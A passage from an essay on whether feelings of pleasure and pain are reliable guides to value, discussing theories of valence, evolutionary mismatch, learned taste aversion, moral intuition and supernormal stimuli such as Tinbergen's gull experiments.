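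To decide between the two descriptions, Martínez and Barlassina ask whether valence carries more information about the world or about what the person will do next. They cite a 1976 experiment by Mower, in which people at different body temperatures rated how pleasant warm and cool stimuli felt. People who were cold found warmth pleasant, and people who were overheated found it unpleasant. If we know only that someone finds a stimulus pleasant, we can't tell whether it is warm or cool, or whether the person is. But we can predict fairly well that they will try to get more of it, and other studies of how people regulate their temperature confirm this. Martínez and Barlassina conclude that the pleasantness is a command.

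An evaluativist could say that the pleasantness represents the combination of the two temperatures as good for the body. Martínez and Barlassina object that this groups together unrelated things, a cold body in warm surroundings and a hot body in cool ones. But the two cases share a simple feature, since in both the surroundings bring the body back towards its normal temperature. Pleasantness may carry a good deal of information about that, so the experiment does not rule out evaluativism. Valence could also be both a representation and a command, though Carruthers objects that the command would be superfluous because the representation of value already explains learning and choice.

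The two sides may also be arguing about different things. *Is valence a unitary and amodal natural kind?* (2026), a conference abstract, argues that researchers have confused the felt character of pleasant and unpleasant experiences with an abstract "common currency" that the brain uses to compare options. Both involve many of the same brain regions, which would make them easy to confuse. If so, the evidence from decision-making may be about the currency and may not show what felt pleasure represents, if anything.

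### A sweet drink without calories

Suppose a hungry person drinks a cola with a calorie-free sweetener and enjoys the taste. On Cutter and Tye's account, the pleasure seems to be false, because it represents the drink as apt to benefit the body, but the drink supplies no energy.

However, their theory also requires that, under optimal conditions, a feeling occurs *because* the harm or benefit is present. The philosopher Adam Pautz, commenting on Martínez's post, shows why this is a problem. He imagines that all red things happen to be radioactive, and that we build a detector that beeps at anything red. If we took the radioactive material out of a red object, the detector would still beep, so it must be responding to the colour, and its beep represents red, not danger. Similarly, people enjoy a sugary cola because of its taste, and would enjoy it just as much without the calories if the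 taste stayed the same. By this reasoning, the pleasure represents sweetness, so it is accurate even when the cola is diet, because diet cola really is sweet. Martínez accepts Pautz's point, but suggests that an earlier version of Tye's theory, which required only a causal correlation, may escape it.

On Kozuch's account, whether the pleasure of drinking a diet cola is true depends on what type of event the drinking belongs to. If the type is "tasting something sweet", the average effect on fitness may well be positive. The pleasure is then true even though this drink does nothing for fitness, just as the pleasure of sex can be true when no conception follows. If the type is "drinking diet cola", the average effect is probably close to zero and the pleasure is an exaggeration. An event fits many types, and Kozuch leaves open which of them a person becomes motivated to seek or avoid. Where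 most sweet food adds to a surplus of calories, the average effect of eating it may also have fallen to zero or below. The pleasure of real sugar would then be false as well, and for someone who already eats too much, it could be further from the truth than the pleasure of the sweetener.

Carruthers's account in *Pleasure and Desire* suggests that the pleasure of a sugar-free drink represents it as more valuable than it is, but that learning might correct the error. His notion of pleasure includes even the unconscious reward signals that the brain receives from the gut when sugar or fat arrives. A sugar-free drink should provide the pleasant taste without the gut signal. If the brain expected both, it should lower the value it stores for the drink, and the pleasure of someone who drinks it regularly would become more accurate over time.

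For an imperativist, the pleasure of the sweetener cannot be false. If its content is "More of this experience!", another sip satisfies it, with or without sugar. Something may still have gone wrong, since the command evolved because obeying it brought energy, and obeying it no longer does. Barlassina accepts that the pleasantness people expect from a decision is only "an imperfect proxy" for its effect on fitness. The suggested explanation is that our ancestors already thought about the future by imagining experiences, and evolution built on that ability. But in *Valence* Barlassina admits to being puzzled why creatures that already had urges to eat and drink also needed pleasant and unpleasant feelings. Until imperativists can explain this, it is hard for them to say exactly what the pleasure of the sweetener has failed to do.

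### Accuracy and well-being

If feelings represent fitness, an accurate feeling may be no guide to how well someone's life is going. Someone who has chosen to stay single and childless may feel a sharp longing at a friend's wedding. The longing could be an accurate sign that being single lowers their fitness, but that life may still suit them best. A feeling that is wrong about fitness can also be a good guide to how someone's life is going. When an adopted child recovers from a serious illness, the parents' joy may greatly overstate the effect on their fitness, but few people would call it a poor sign that something has gone well for them.

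On Cutter and Tye's account, pain represents a disturbance as bad *for the person*. This sounds closer to well-being, but they define harm in terms of functions. If these are the functions that natural selection gave the body, a successful vasectomy harms a man even if it makes him much better off. On Carruthers's account, the pleasant prospect of chocolate cake leads people to judge that eating it would be good. If "good" means good for them, this judgement is about more than adaptive value, so it can be false even when the feeling is accurate.

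If feelings are commands, we can ask whether they are worth obeying. Barlassina and Khan Hayward quote an example from Martínez in which Iris has had toothache for hours. She has already arranged to see a dentist in the morning and can do nothing more for the tooth, so the pain is now "just spam", and she should reduce its effect on her if she can. Barlassina and Khan Hayward doubt that pain works this way, because most people immediately want to be rid of a pain, before considering whether they can treat its cause. But on either version of imperativism, Iris can take a painkiller without having found any mistake in the pain. Her reasons for taking it come from what obeying the command would achieve rather than from the command itself.

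Commands can still be evidence. An order to leave a building is neither true nor false, but it is good evidence of a fire if people rarely give it for any other reason. If the managers start holding a drill every morning, the same order becomes poor evidence. Pleasures and pains could become poor evidence in the same way whether they are representations or commands, so the case for distrusting them in new environments does not depend on evaluativism.

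## Evolutionary mismatch, its tests and the role of learning

Biologists call it evolutionary mismatch when a change of environment makes a trait harmful. In *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It*, Lloyd, Rao and colleagues (2024) describe each case with three terms: a trait (T), the environment in which it evolved (E1) and a different environment (E2). T is mismatched to E2 if it does harm there that it did not do in E1.

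Their clearest example concerns aquatic insects, which find water by the polarised light it reflects. Solar panels reflect such light even more strongly, so the insects lay their eggs on the panels and leave no descendants. T is the attraction to polarised light, E1 is a landscape with ponds, and E2 is a landscape with solar panels. Horváth and colleagues measured the light from both surfaces and tested which surface several species preferred. They then added white borders to the panels, which made the panels 10 to 26 times less attractive to the insects.

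The trait (T) need not have been useful in the earlier environment (E1). Birds on remote islands often evolve to have no fear of mammals. Fearlessness may have left them more time for other things, or it may have spread by chance because nothing selected against it. In either case, fearlessness is disastrous when people bring predators to the island. A feeling can therefore be mismatched even if it was never a good signal of anything.

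For Lloyd and colleagues, "harm" usually means lower fitness, but it can also mean lower welfare, as with a painful disease of old age that hardly affects how many children people have. They do not count a change as a mismatch if it leaves the trait harmless or makes it more useful. Under a more neutral, functional definition, a mismatch exists whenever the environment stops a trait from doing what selection favoured it for, or makes it worse at doing it, whether the result is good or bad. For example, shivering evolved because it warms the body, and it almost never does so in a well-heated house, but nobody is worse off. The functional definition is better suited to asking whether feelings track value, because it leaves open whether a feeling that no longer serves its original function misleads people.

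### Kinds of mismatch and their effects

*The Evolutionary Mismatch Hypothesis*, by Li, van Vugt and Colarelli, distinguishes "forced" from "hijacked" mismatches. In a forced mismatch, the organism has no alternative to the new environment. For example, children who grow up mostly indoors have few distant or moving things to look at, which may be why so many become short-sighted. In a hijacked mismatch, the organism prefers a new stimulus to the one its response evolved for, as when people choose sweets over fruit. Humans don't cause all such mismatches. Cuckoo chicks, for example, beg so loudly that other birds feed them in preference to their own young. Feelings matter most in hijacked mismatches, because the animal harms itself by choosing what it likes better.

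Li and colleagues also classify mismatches by cause, much as Yong and colleagues do, but add a category for cues that disappear. For example, many parents no longer live near relatives, whose help may once have been a cue for when to have children. Li and colleagues also describe normal responses that now have worse results, such as the preference for tall, physically strong leaders, which made sense when leaders hunted and fought but makes less sense when they run a company.

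Effects on fitness and effects on the individual are separate matters, and Li and colleagues give an example of each combination.

| | Worse for the individual | Better for the individual |
|---|---|---|
| **Lowers fitness** | Eating large amounts of refined sugar | Contraception, for people who do not want children |
| **Raises fitness** | Favouring relatives over better-qualified people in a business | Internet dating, for people whom many others find attractive |

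The nepotism example is awkward because nepotism mostly harms the relatives' colleagues, not the person who hired them. The contraception example is more instructive. People still desire and enjoy sex much as they did before, but with contraception it no longer leads to children. This lowers fitness but may raise well-being, because people can decide whether and when to have children without giving up sex.

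How much well-being rises depends partly on what well-being is. On a desire theory, someone who wants no children and has none is better off for it. For a hedonist, it depends on how much pleasure and pain the children would have brought. Someone who counts raising a family as an objective good might think that a few people who use contraception miss something valuable, even if they never regret it. Oral contraceptives may also affect well-being by suppressing hormones that normally influence how people choose and keep partners. Li and colleagues cite studies in which women on the pill had different preferences in men and were more jealous, but these correlations do not show that the pill was the cause.

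By Lloyd and colleagues' definition, contraception creates a mismatch if harm means lower fitness, but perhaps not if it means lower welfare. The philosopher Morris uses an analogy between environmental causes of illness and of lower fitness to propose that medical researchers use mismatch to narrow their search for treatments. This modest use of the idea does not require the two kinds of cause to be the same.

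Environmental change can also be good for fitness and well-being. The psychologist Stewart-Williams points out that people built the modern world largely to suit themselves, so it meets many evolved needs better than natural environments did, with clean water, glasses and heating. For much of human history, about half of all children died before age five, whereas now the great majority survive. A parent's love for a child is probably at least as good a guide to value in a country with vaccines as in one without them.

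### What a claim of mismatch must show

Lloyd and colleagues list the evidence needed for a complete case that a trait is mismatched. Researchers should specify the population and the trait, and show that people inherit the trait, that it existed in E1, and that it is associated with some harm in E2. They should also identify how it causes that harm. If they claim that the trait was useful in E1, they need evidence that it promoted fitness there and of how it did so. Few human cases meet all these requirements, and Lloyd and colleagues treat support for a mismatch as a matter of degree.

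Lea, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Applying an evolutionary mismatch framework to understand disease susceptibility*, use three criteria to identify evolutionary mismatch in human diseases. The disease should be more common or more severe in the new environment than in one like the ancestral environment. A specific difference between the two environments should explain this, and a known bodily or genetic mechanism should connect that difference to the disease.

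Cardiovascular disease largely meets the first two criteria. It is rare among people who live by hunting, gathering, herding or small-scale farming, and their blood pressure and cholesterol rise little with age. One relevant difference is that people in these societies are generally 5 to 10 times as active as adults in industrial ones. The Hadza get about 944 minutes of moderate to vigorous activity a week, and the Tsimane of Bolivia about 924. People in industrial countries who are equally active have similarly low rates of the disease. Part of the mechanism is also known, since exercise makes the arteries more elastic and reduces inflammation.

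Comparisons within a single people help rule out genetic differences as the explanation. The Turkana of north-west Kenya have traditionally been nomadic herders who got about 80% of their diet from animal products. *Built environment is a key driver of cardiometabolic health* (2026) notes that Turkana living in cities have more body fat, higher cholesterol and higher blood pressure than those living traditionally. But city life changes food, work and housing at once, so this comparison alone can't identify which change is responsible.

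There is less genetic evidence. Lea and colleagues find only a handful of clear cases in which a gene variant that selection once favoured now causes disease. The best involves the gene *APOL1*. Some of its variants are common in Africa because they protect against the parasites that cause sleeping sickness. African Americans who inherit them get little benefit and have a higher risk of kidney disease.

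Even a strong case that arterial disease results from mismatch is only indirect evidence about feelings. The disease results from many older traits interacting with a new environment, and is not itself a trait that evolved in E1. A liking for sugar and fat is only one of those older traits. To show directly that this liking promoted fitness, researchers would have to compare our ancestors with similar people who lacked it, but as Lloyd and colleagues observe, nobody can produce a human being who does not like sugar and fat. The argument that the liking promoted fitness therefore relies on what such foods provide and how scarce they were.

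Postpartum depression is a much weaker case. Hahn-Holbrook and Haselton, whose work Li and colleagues describe, suggest that modern conditions cause it. New mothers in modern societies often have less help from relatives, breastfeed less, get less sun and exercise, and eat less omega-3 fat than mothers in traditional societies. Each of these differences increases inflammation, which may set off mechanisms that evolved to make people slow down when ill or under stress.

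Hagen proposed instead that postpartum depression is an adaptation that leads a mother to invest less in a baby when the prospects of raising it are poor, for instance because it is ill or nobody will help her. On both accounts, mothers with little support should be depressed more often. They are, so the correlations researchers have found so far fit both.

To establish a mismatch, one would also need to know whether the condition is rarer in societies more like ancestral ones. There is little evidence of this kind for any mental disorder. Hunt, Ready and Jaeggi (2026), in *Evolutionary research on mental health in non-industrialized contexts*, report that evolutionary psychiatrists have done scant research outside industrial societies. The difference between the two explanations matters for what the mother's feelings indicate. If Hagen is right, her low mood is an accurate response to a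 lack of help or to her baby's poor health. If the mismatch account is right, it may be a response to inflammation from too little sun and exercise, which has no bearing on the baby's prospects. (She may need treatment in either case.)

### Criticisms

Critics object that we know too little about past environments to say what has changed. This is a real difficulty for feelings, because they leave no fossils. Researchers therefore rely heavily on present-day foragers and herders, whom *Beyond Comorbidity* (2026) describes as valuable but imperfect evidence about the past. Lea and colleagues likewise warn that no living population is ancestral. Sometimes the original environment (E1) still exists, as ponds do for insects, but nobody can observe the social world in which shame or loneliness evolved.

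A related objection is that there was never one ancestral environment. *What are Mental Disorders?* (2024) doubts that it helps to speak of "a default way of being human" based on prehistory, because brains are plastic and culture is always changing them. Lloyd and colleagues agree that there is no single E1 and define it separately for each trait. Some genes that affect human appetite are so old that nematode worms have them too, while some features of our digestion may date from plant-eating primates, the first cooks or early farmers. Conditions also varied within each period, which is why people from regions with strong seasons evolved skin that tans.

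This answers the objection but makes the theory harder to apply. A general remark about Stone Age minds in modern cities explains very little, because each feeling needs its own account of its evolutionary history. The argument for distrusting feelings depends on the premise that human environments have changed "in the relevant ways", and this has to be established separately for each feeling.

Humans have also kept evolving since the Stone Age. Most mammals lose the ability to digest milk sugar after infancy, but many adults in parts of Europe and Africa keep it. This ability evolved separately in the two regions, through different mutations, after people there began keeping dairy animals. Some feelings could have changed over the same few thousand years. But information technology has been widespread for only about two generations, and selection acts slowly on harms that come late in life.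 Even a very long time may not be enough for evolution to correct a mismatch. RuBisCO, the enzyme plants use to capture carbon, evolved when the air contained almost no oxygen. Oxygen still interferes with it, and living things have evolved ways to limit the damage instead of replacing the enzyme.

The best-known criticism is that claims of mismatch are "just-so stories", plausible tales about the past that nobody has tested. Lloyd and colleagues reply that a just-so story is an untested hypothesis, and that every hypothesis starts out as one. This is a fair defence of proposing such hypotheses, but not of believing them before they are tested. In 1962 the geneticist James Neel proposed the "thrifty genotype" hypothesis, which holds that genes that once helped people store fat for hard times now make them prone to diabetes. According to *Integrating the Thrifty Genotype and Evolutionary Mismatch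 Hypotheses* (2024), there is still little evidence that selection favoured these genes or that they help anyone in non-industrial environments.

Some philosophers have also complained that "mismatch" is vague. Bourrat and Griffiths reply in *The Idea of Mismatch in Evolutionary Medicine* that researchers who build models and run experiments use the word in several senses because they distinguish several kinds of mismatch within a rigorous theory. This defence applies better to evolutionary medicine than to popular writing about modern unhappiness.

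Recent reviews continue to extend the idea of mismatch. *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis* (2025) finds growing evidence that industrial environments impair functions needed for survival and reproduction, but treats mismatch as only a possible explanation. *The Evolutionary Misfit* (2025) applies the idea to metabolism, immunity and the daily rhythm of sleep, among other things. This evidence is mostly about bodies, and the evidence that whole classes of human feeling are mismatched is much weaker. It would be weaker still if people's feelings adjusted to new surroundings as they grew up.

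### How experience retrains feelings

The argument for distrusting feelings is that their link with value can weaken when the environment changes. The strongest reply is that feelings also change within a single lifetime. Animals find what psychologists call *primary reinforcers*, such as food, warmth and pain, rewarding or punishing without having to learn to. *Secondary reinforcers*, such as money, become rewarding or punishing by association.

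Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, uses a rat in a maze to explain how secondary reinforcers build on one another. The rat turns right out of a red room and happens to find cheese, so it comes to like being in the red room. If it later enters the red room from a blue one, it starts to like the blue room as well, although it has never eaten there. A common rule for this kind of learning is

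new value = old value + *α* × (value of what came next − old value),

where *α*, between 0 and 1, is the speed of learning. Suppose that the cheese is worth 10 and *α* is ½. The first time the rat finds the cheese, the value of the red room rises from 0 to 5. On the next run, the blue room leads to a room worth 5, so its value rises to 2.5, and the red room's value then rises to 7.5. After many runs both are worth nearly 10. If someone then removes the cheese, a single empty visit halves the value of the red room, and the blue room follows.

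This is how people come to have feelings about things no ancestor met, such as banknotes and ringtones, and how those feelings stay roughly up to date. But this depends on the reward itself, such as the cheese, still being good for the animal. Greene imagines that a rat's favourite food contains a poison that the rat can't detect and that kills it after a long time. The food still tastes good, so the rat keeps valuing the rooms that lead to it. This kind of learning is good at finding new routes to old rewards, but it doesn't test whether those rewards are still worth having.

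Learning can change the reward itself. In the 1950s and 1960s, the psychologist John Garcia and his colleagues showed that rats which became ill after drinking sweetened water later avoided it, even though rats normally like sweetness. In one experiment, Garcia and Koelling gave rats flavoured water while lights flashed and a device clicked. Rats that they then made ill later avoided the flavour, but not the lights and clicks. Rats that received electric shocks did the reverse. Learned taste aversion, often called the Garcia effect, can form after a single experience, and it can form even when the illness starts hours after the meal. Most other learning by association requires a much shorter gap.

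The Garcia effect can make disgust a good guide to foods that no ancestor ate, but it can also mislead in a new environment. People having chemotherapy often come to dislike whatever they ate shortly before a session, even though the drug, not the food, made them sick. For nearly all of evolutionary history, nausea after a meal was good evidence that the food was bad.

Animals also learn from a food's nutrients. If researchers give a rat two flavours and put sugar directly into its stomach whenever it drinks one of them, the rat comes to prefer that flavour, even though it never tastes the sugar. Similar experiments with people have had less consistent results. To the extent that people do learn this way, it helps them discover which unfamiliar foods provide energy, but it also leads them to prefer those foods when they already get too much energy. Where cheap, calorie-rich food is plentiful,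 this learning could strengthen the preferences that lead people to overeat.

### Railton and Greene on trusting feelings

The philosopher Peter Railton makes the best-known case for trusting learned feelings in *The affective dog and its rational tale* (2014). He argues that moral intuitions come from a flexible learning system that people share with other mammals, and opposes the view that they are quick, automatic reactions. The dispute began with moral intuitions, but the arguments apply to any feeling that guides choice.

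Railton's main example is a fictional defence lawyer in a murder trial. Her evidence is strong, but she increasingly senses that she is not reaching the jury. She gives up her usual cool, methodical style, speaks from the heart and wins. Her unease came from years of watching people's faces in court, not from an inborn reflex, and it was a better guide than her plan.

Much simpler animals can also do more than repeat what was rewarded before. *Moral Learning* (Railton, 2017) describes recordings from the brains of rats that had explored a maze. While the rats rested, their brains replayed routes through the maze, especially in the parts they had visited least, and began to construct shortcuts they had never taken. When a rat came to a fork, activity in its mental map traced each path ahead before the rat chose one. Feelings that draw on a model like this could be useful in situations the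 animal has never faced.

Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, is more cautious. Interviewed for *Joshua Greene studies the scientific basis for moral decision-making* (Saalfield, 2011), Greene granted that emotions do a lot of good but added that they "get us into trouble in situations that they weren't designed for". The paper on rats concedes that learning plays a larger part in moral intuition than Greene once thought, but argues that this does not make the intuitions trustworthy. Learning produces good intuitions only if a person has good data (experience of cases like the ones they now face) and good training (feedback that agrees with what they value). Someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean may do well in the Mediterranean but badly at an ice hole in Manitoba. Someone whose instructor praised them for landing the wrong fish will fish badly everywhere.

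A feeling produced by learning can also be slow to change. In one type of experiment, a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then removes the rat, lets it eat until it wants no more, and returns it to the lever. Under some conditions, the rat starts pressing again because pressing itself has come to feel worthwhile. Greene thinks something similar happens when people consider pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Pushing people off bridges nearly always does terrible harm for no good reason, so it feels terrible even in a story where it saves lives. People can't make the feeling go away, even if they overrule it.

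Railton gives a more favourable reading of people's disgust at another well-known story. An adult brother and sister sleep together once, using contraception, and are happy that they did. Most people condemn them but struggle to explain why. Railton argues that the pair took a reckless risk with their relationship, and that people's disgust may be a response to this risk even if they can't put it into words. This reading and the less favourable one are both plausible. On both, the disgust reflects what usually happens, but they differ over whether it is a good guide to an unusual case.

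It is not always clear which cases are unusual, and *Neurons and normativity* (Dale, 2020) criticises Greene's notion of unfamiliarity. A video call is new in one sense, but a friend's hurt expression means much the same on a screen as across a table. The test is whether the features a feeling responds to still go with the same consequences. A problem can look familiar and fail this test, as a sweet drink does.

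Greene says that he and Railton disagree only in emphasis. Railton accepts that learned feelings are no better than the experience behind them, which may be too narrow or biased. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* argues that philosophers who appeal to their intuitions must still give some reason to trust them, however sophisticated the learning that produced them. Greene cites a joint paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long taken opposite sides in a similar debate about expert judgement. They agreed that an intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to predict and the person has had a real chance to learn its regularities. The lawyer had that chance because jurors react to her all day, but nobody gets a comparable chance to learn from their feelings what sugar does to their arteries.

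### When learning can repair a mismatch

Learning is most likely to correct a feeling when the consequences of acting on it are prompt, frequent and felt. Delay makes it hard to connect a result with its cause, because many other things happen in between. Animals can learn to avoid a food that was followed by sickness hours later (the Garcia effect), but learning over such long delays is limited to links between food and sickness. Frequency matters because single outcomes are often due to luck. A consequence that nobody feels, such as high blood pressure, cannot directly correct the feeling that led to it.

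Experience can train a person's feelings about sunburn well but barely train their feelings about skin cancer. Sunburn hurts within hours and happens often enough for most people to learn how long they can stay in the sun. Skin cancer may appear decades later, after thousands of sunny days, so it doesn't feel like the result of any particular afternoon.

Sometimes a feeling prevents the experience that would correct it. Yong and colleagues suggest that people evolved to be wary of strangers because strangers could carry unfamiliar diseases, and that this wariness now contributes to prejudice in diverse cities where the danger is small. People who avoid strangers because of it have few of the harmless meetings that might change it. Learning from others can make up for a lack of direct experience, but Lloyd and colleagues note that in animals it can also pass on outdated information.

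For learning to help, the feedback must also agree with the value in question. The energy from a sugary drink comes promptly and often, and may be felt, but it reinforces the habit even in someone who already eats too much. So learning reduces the number of cases in which the link between feelings and value can weaken, but doesn't eliminate them. The strongest remaining cases are those where the harm is slow, rare or imperceptible, or where a prompt reward comes first.

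In those cases people have to rely on what they know. Greene compares this to switching a camera from automatic to manual settings, which is slower but works in conditions the manufacturer did not foresee. Knowledge alone may not change the feeling, and a person who knows that sugar is harmful can still enjoy cake. But people can use what they know to arrange new feedback. The drug Antabuse, for example, makes people feel sick soon after they drink alcohol, so they feel an unpleasant effect long before the slower harms of drinking appear. Doctors prescribe it because they know, from evidence other than how drinking feels, that the patient would be better off without alcohol.

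## Supernormal stimuli in animals and in human diets

A supernormal stimulus is an exaggerated stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural stimulus for which the response evolved. An oystercatcher, for example, will choose to sit on an egg much larger than its own. Oystercatchers don't lay eggs that large, so the preference did them no harm and selection had no chance to remove it. Learning doesn't correct such preferences in advance either, because an animal gets no feedback about things it has never encountered.

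An animal can't store in advance the right response to everything it might encounter. Enquist, Arak and colleagues (2002) point out in *Spectacular phenomena and limits to rationality in genetic and cultural evolution* that a sense organ with just 1,000 receptors, each either on or off, has 2<sup>1000</sup> possible patterns of activity, far more than any brain or genome could list. Animals therefore have to treat new things much as they treat similar familiar ones, which psychologists call generalisation.

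Enquist and colleagues also simulated how others can exploit the gap. In each of 15,000 generations, "reactors" decided how much effort to spend on "actors", as a female bird might decide how much to invest in breeding when a male is present. An effort of 0.5 was best for the reactors, but the actors always gained from more. The effort stayed at 0.5 when actors could have only one appearance. But when mutations could change their appearance, some actors evolved appearances that drew more effort, because the reactors' responses to appearances not yet used had drifted at random. Selection then weakened the response to each successful appearance, but other effective ones kept arising.

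### Generalisation and peak shift

Psychologists measure generalisation by training an animal to respond to one stimulus and then testing it with others. Pigeons that have learned to respond to a 1,000 Hz tone respond less the further a test tone is from 1,000 Hz. A graph of these responses is called a generalisation gradient, and it normally peaks at or near the trained stimulus.

The peak can move if the animal also learns that a similar stimulus brings no reward. In a 1959 experiment, Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at a 550-nanometre light, but not at a light with a slightly longer wavelength. The pigeons then pecked most at wavelengths shorter than 550 nanometres. The closer the unrewarded light was to the rewarded one, the larger this "peak shift" was.

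The traditional explanation is that the effects of reward and non-reward both spread to similar stimuli. Suppose that each effect has a strength of 10 at its own wavelength, and that this falls to 8, 4, 1 and 0 in successive steps of 10 nanometres. If the rewarded light is at 550 and the unrewarded one at 560, the pigeon responds most strongly to 540, which it has never seen.

| Wavelength (nm) | Effect of reward at 550 | Effect of non-reward at 560 | Net tendency to peck |
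|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 530 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 540 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 550 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 560 | 8 | 10 | −2 |

If the unrewarded light were at 590 instead, it would have no effect at 550, and the peak would stay there. According to *When time matters*, the peak should also not shift when there are unrewarded stimuli on both sides of the rewarded one. An animal that has experienced both too little and too much of something therefore has a limit on its preference that the oystercatcher lacks.

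Bell-shaped effects like these can't explain responses that keep rising as a stimulus becomes more intense. Ghirlanda and Enquist, in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, propose a different calculation, which starts from the activity that a stimulus produces in each receptor. The "overlap" of two stimuli is what we get by multiplying their activities receptor by receptor and adding up the results. The tendency to respond to a stimulus *s* then depends on

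(overlap of *s* with the positive stimulus) − (overlap of *s* with the negative stimulus).

They apply this to ringed plovers, which lay light brown eggs with dark brown speckles on sand or gravel. In 1937, Koehler and Zagarus found that the birds preferred white dummy eggs with black speckles. If one receptor responds to the brightness of the egg's background colour and another to the brightness of a speckle, on a scale from 0 to 10, sand might produce (5, 5), a real egg (7, 3) and the dummy (10, 0). With the real egg as the positive stimulus and sand as the negative one, sand scores 50 − 50 = 0, the real egg 58 − 50 = 8, and the dummy 70 − 50 = 20. The dummy scores highest because it differs from sand in the same way as a real egg does, but by a larger amount.

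These scores rank the stimuli but don't predict how much more often a plover would choose the dummy. Ghirlanda and Enquist also call their explanation provisional, because Koehler and Zagarus tried no other dummies. But the explanation can be tested. An egg with a dark background and pale speckles, say (3, 7), would score −8, so plovers should like it less than a plain sand-coloured egg.

Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) reviewed about a century of such experiments in *A century of generalization* and found similar patterns in insects, fish, birds and mammals, including humans. They see no difference in principle between peak shift, which psychologists usually study in learned responses, and supernormal stimulation, which biologists usually study in inborn ones. Responses rise well above their usual level mainly when a new stimulus is more intense than the familiar one, and rise much less when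 it differs in some other way. If feelings follow the same pattern, we should expect the largest errors where people can increase a stimulus's intensity, such as its sweetness or loudness.

### Tinbergen's gulls

The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen made supernormal stimuli famous. Herring gull chicks peck at the red patch on their parent's yellow beak, and the parent responds by bringing up food. Tinbergen showed chicks cardboard heads with patches of different colours. In the data he published in 1948, the chicks pecked more at a black patch than a red one, although textbooks often cite the results as proof that chicks prefer red. Tinbergen attributed this to having shown the red-patched head more often than any other, and he later adjusted the figures.

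The biologist Carel ten Cate found the original data sheets and cardboard models at Leiden University. Machteld (2013), a former student of ten Cate's, describes the find and quotes his conclusion that Tinbergen's later accounts became "more and more detached from the original data". In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) repeated the experiment with copies of the models to test whether Tinbergen's adjustment was right. Red came first when they showed every patch equally often, but when they showed red more often than the others, the chicks lost interest in it and it did not come first. Tinbergen's guess was therefore about right, although he had described an experiment he never carried out.

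The red patch is the natural stimulus. In 1950, Tinbergen and Perdeck reported a supernormal one, a long, thin red rod with three white rings near its tip. They did not test statistically whether chicks preferred it to a model head. Ross-Smith (2009) tested this in a closely related species in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*. The chicks pecked at the rod about 21.7 times in 30 seconds and at a model head about 17.1 times, so the effect was real but fairly modest.

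Ross-Smith then gave the model head one feature of the rod at a time. White rings raised the rate from 10.4 pecks to 17.1, and an all-red beak raised it to 13.9. Making the beak longer or thinner had almost no effect. This fits Hailman's earlier experiment on another species, *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*, which found no clear advantage for a long, thin beak over a normal one. Exaggeration also had limits, as chicks pecked most at rods about 3 to 4.5 mm thick and less at much thinner or thicker ones.

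Even in this textbook case, it is uncertain which natural stimulus the rod exaggerates. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the rod resembled a parent's beak from below, which is how a newly hatched chick might first see it, but a model of that view drew no more pecks than an ordinary head. Adult gulls also do not have white rings on their beaks, and chicks of gull species without a red patch still respond strongly to the rod. Ross-Smith suggests that the rod appeals to an inborn taste for food such as reddish, segmented worms, but could not rule out that the preference is a by-product of the chick's nervous system.

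The evidence on eggs is easier to interpret. Tinbergen's pupil Gerard Baerends made about 200 fake eggs and put them in gull nests on the island of Terschelling. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, gulls ignored flat eggs but did everything they could to retrieve a very large one, even if it was square with rounded corners. Ghirlanda and Enquist describe brightness tests in which gulls chose the lighter of two grey eggs but did not reliably choose a white egg over a grey one.

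### Beer bottles and evolutionary traps

In 1983 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that male jewel beetles in Western Australia were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The shiny brown glass, with small bumps near the base, probably reflects light much as a female's wing cases do. KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013) describes how the two researchers put four bottles on open ground. Within 30 minutes two had attracted beetles. Six males mounted the bottles in all, and none left until the researchers removed them. Another male held on to a bottle while ants bit his genitals.

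This test offered the males only bottles, so it doesn't show that they prefer bottles to females, although people often cite the bottles as a supernormal stimulus. A male may also stay on a bottle so long because nothing ends the encounter, whereas something would with a female.

The bottles are a clearer example of an evolutionary trap, in which an animal chooses something that lowers its fitness because it resembles something that used to raise it. Biologists call the trap ecological when the animal is choosing a place to live or breed. *Comparative cognition for conservationists* traces such traps to the normal habit of treating similar things alike. This habit helps prey flee from a new predator that looks like a familiar one, but it also leads seabirds and turtles to eat plastic that looks and moves like their food.

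Supernormal stimuli and traps do not always occur together. Plastic can kill a turtle even if it looks no better than prey, and a chick loses very little by pecking at a supernormal striped rod for half a minute. The solar panels that draw aquatic insects away from ponds are both a supernormal stimulus and a trap. Learning may release animals from some traps, but *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* notes that others give an animal only one chance in its life to respond.

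Researchers rarely use the term "trap" for humans. *Evolution of the polycrisis* suggests that this may have discouraged them from studying which cues keep people in harmful habits, and gives eating too much sugar as a possible human example. Comparing such habits to traps is useful because it separates whether a tempting product draws an unusually strong response from whether responding does harm.

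### Extending the idea to people

The Harvard psychologist Deirdre Barrett argues in *Supernormal Stimuli* that people make such stimuli for themselves. Her examples include sugary drinks, chips, stuffed animals with huge eyes, pornography, television, and speeches about menacing enemies. She argues that they appeal to instincts that evolved to direct attention to rare necessities, and that people can resist them because, unlike Tinbergen's birds, people have brains large enough for self-control. Other writers have added drugs, social media and AI companions to the list.

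Enquist and colleagues offer some theoretical support, arguing that human behaviour may be especially open to manipulation because cultural innovations appear much faster than genetic ones. A company that tests hundreds of recipes and keeps those that sell is searching for strong responses in roughly the same way as the actors in their simulation. But the company may also find many other things that increase sales, including low prices and convenient packaging.

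Some of Barrett's examples are better than others. A sugary drink such as cola is not sweeter than anything our ancestors tasted, since cola is only about 11% sugar and honey is about 80%. The biggest change was in the supply of sugar, as it was in Britain when sugar rationing ended. A doughnut may be a better candidate because few natural foods contain so much sugar and fat together. Even so, overeating doughnuts would not show that people enjoy them more than any natural food. People may overeat them because doughnuts are cheap and always available, or because they can eat a lot of calories before they feel full.

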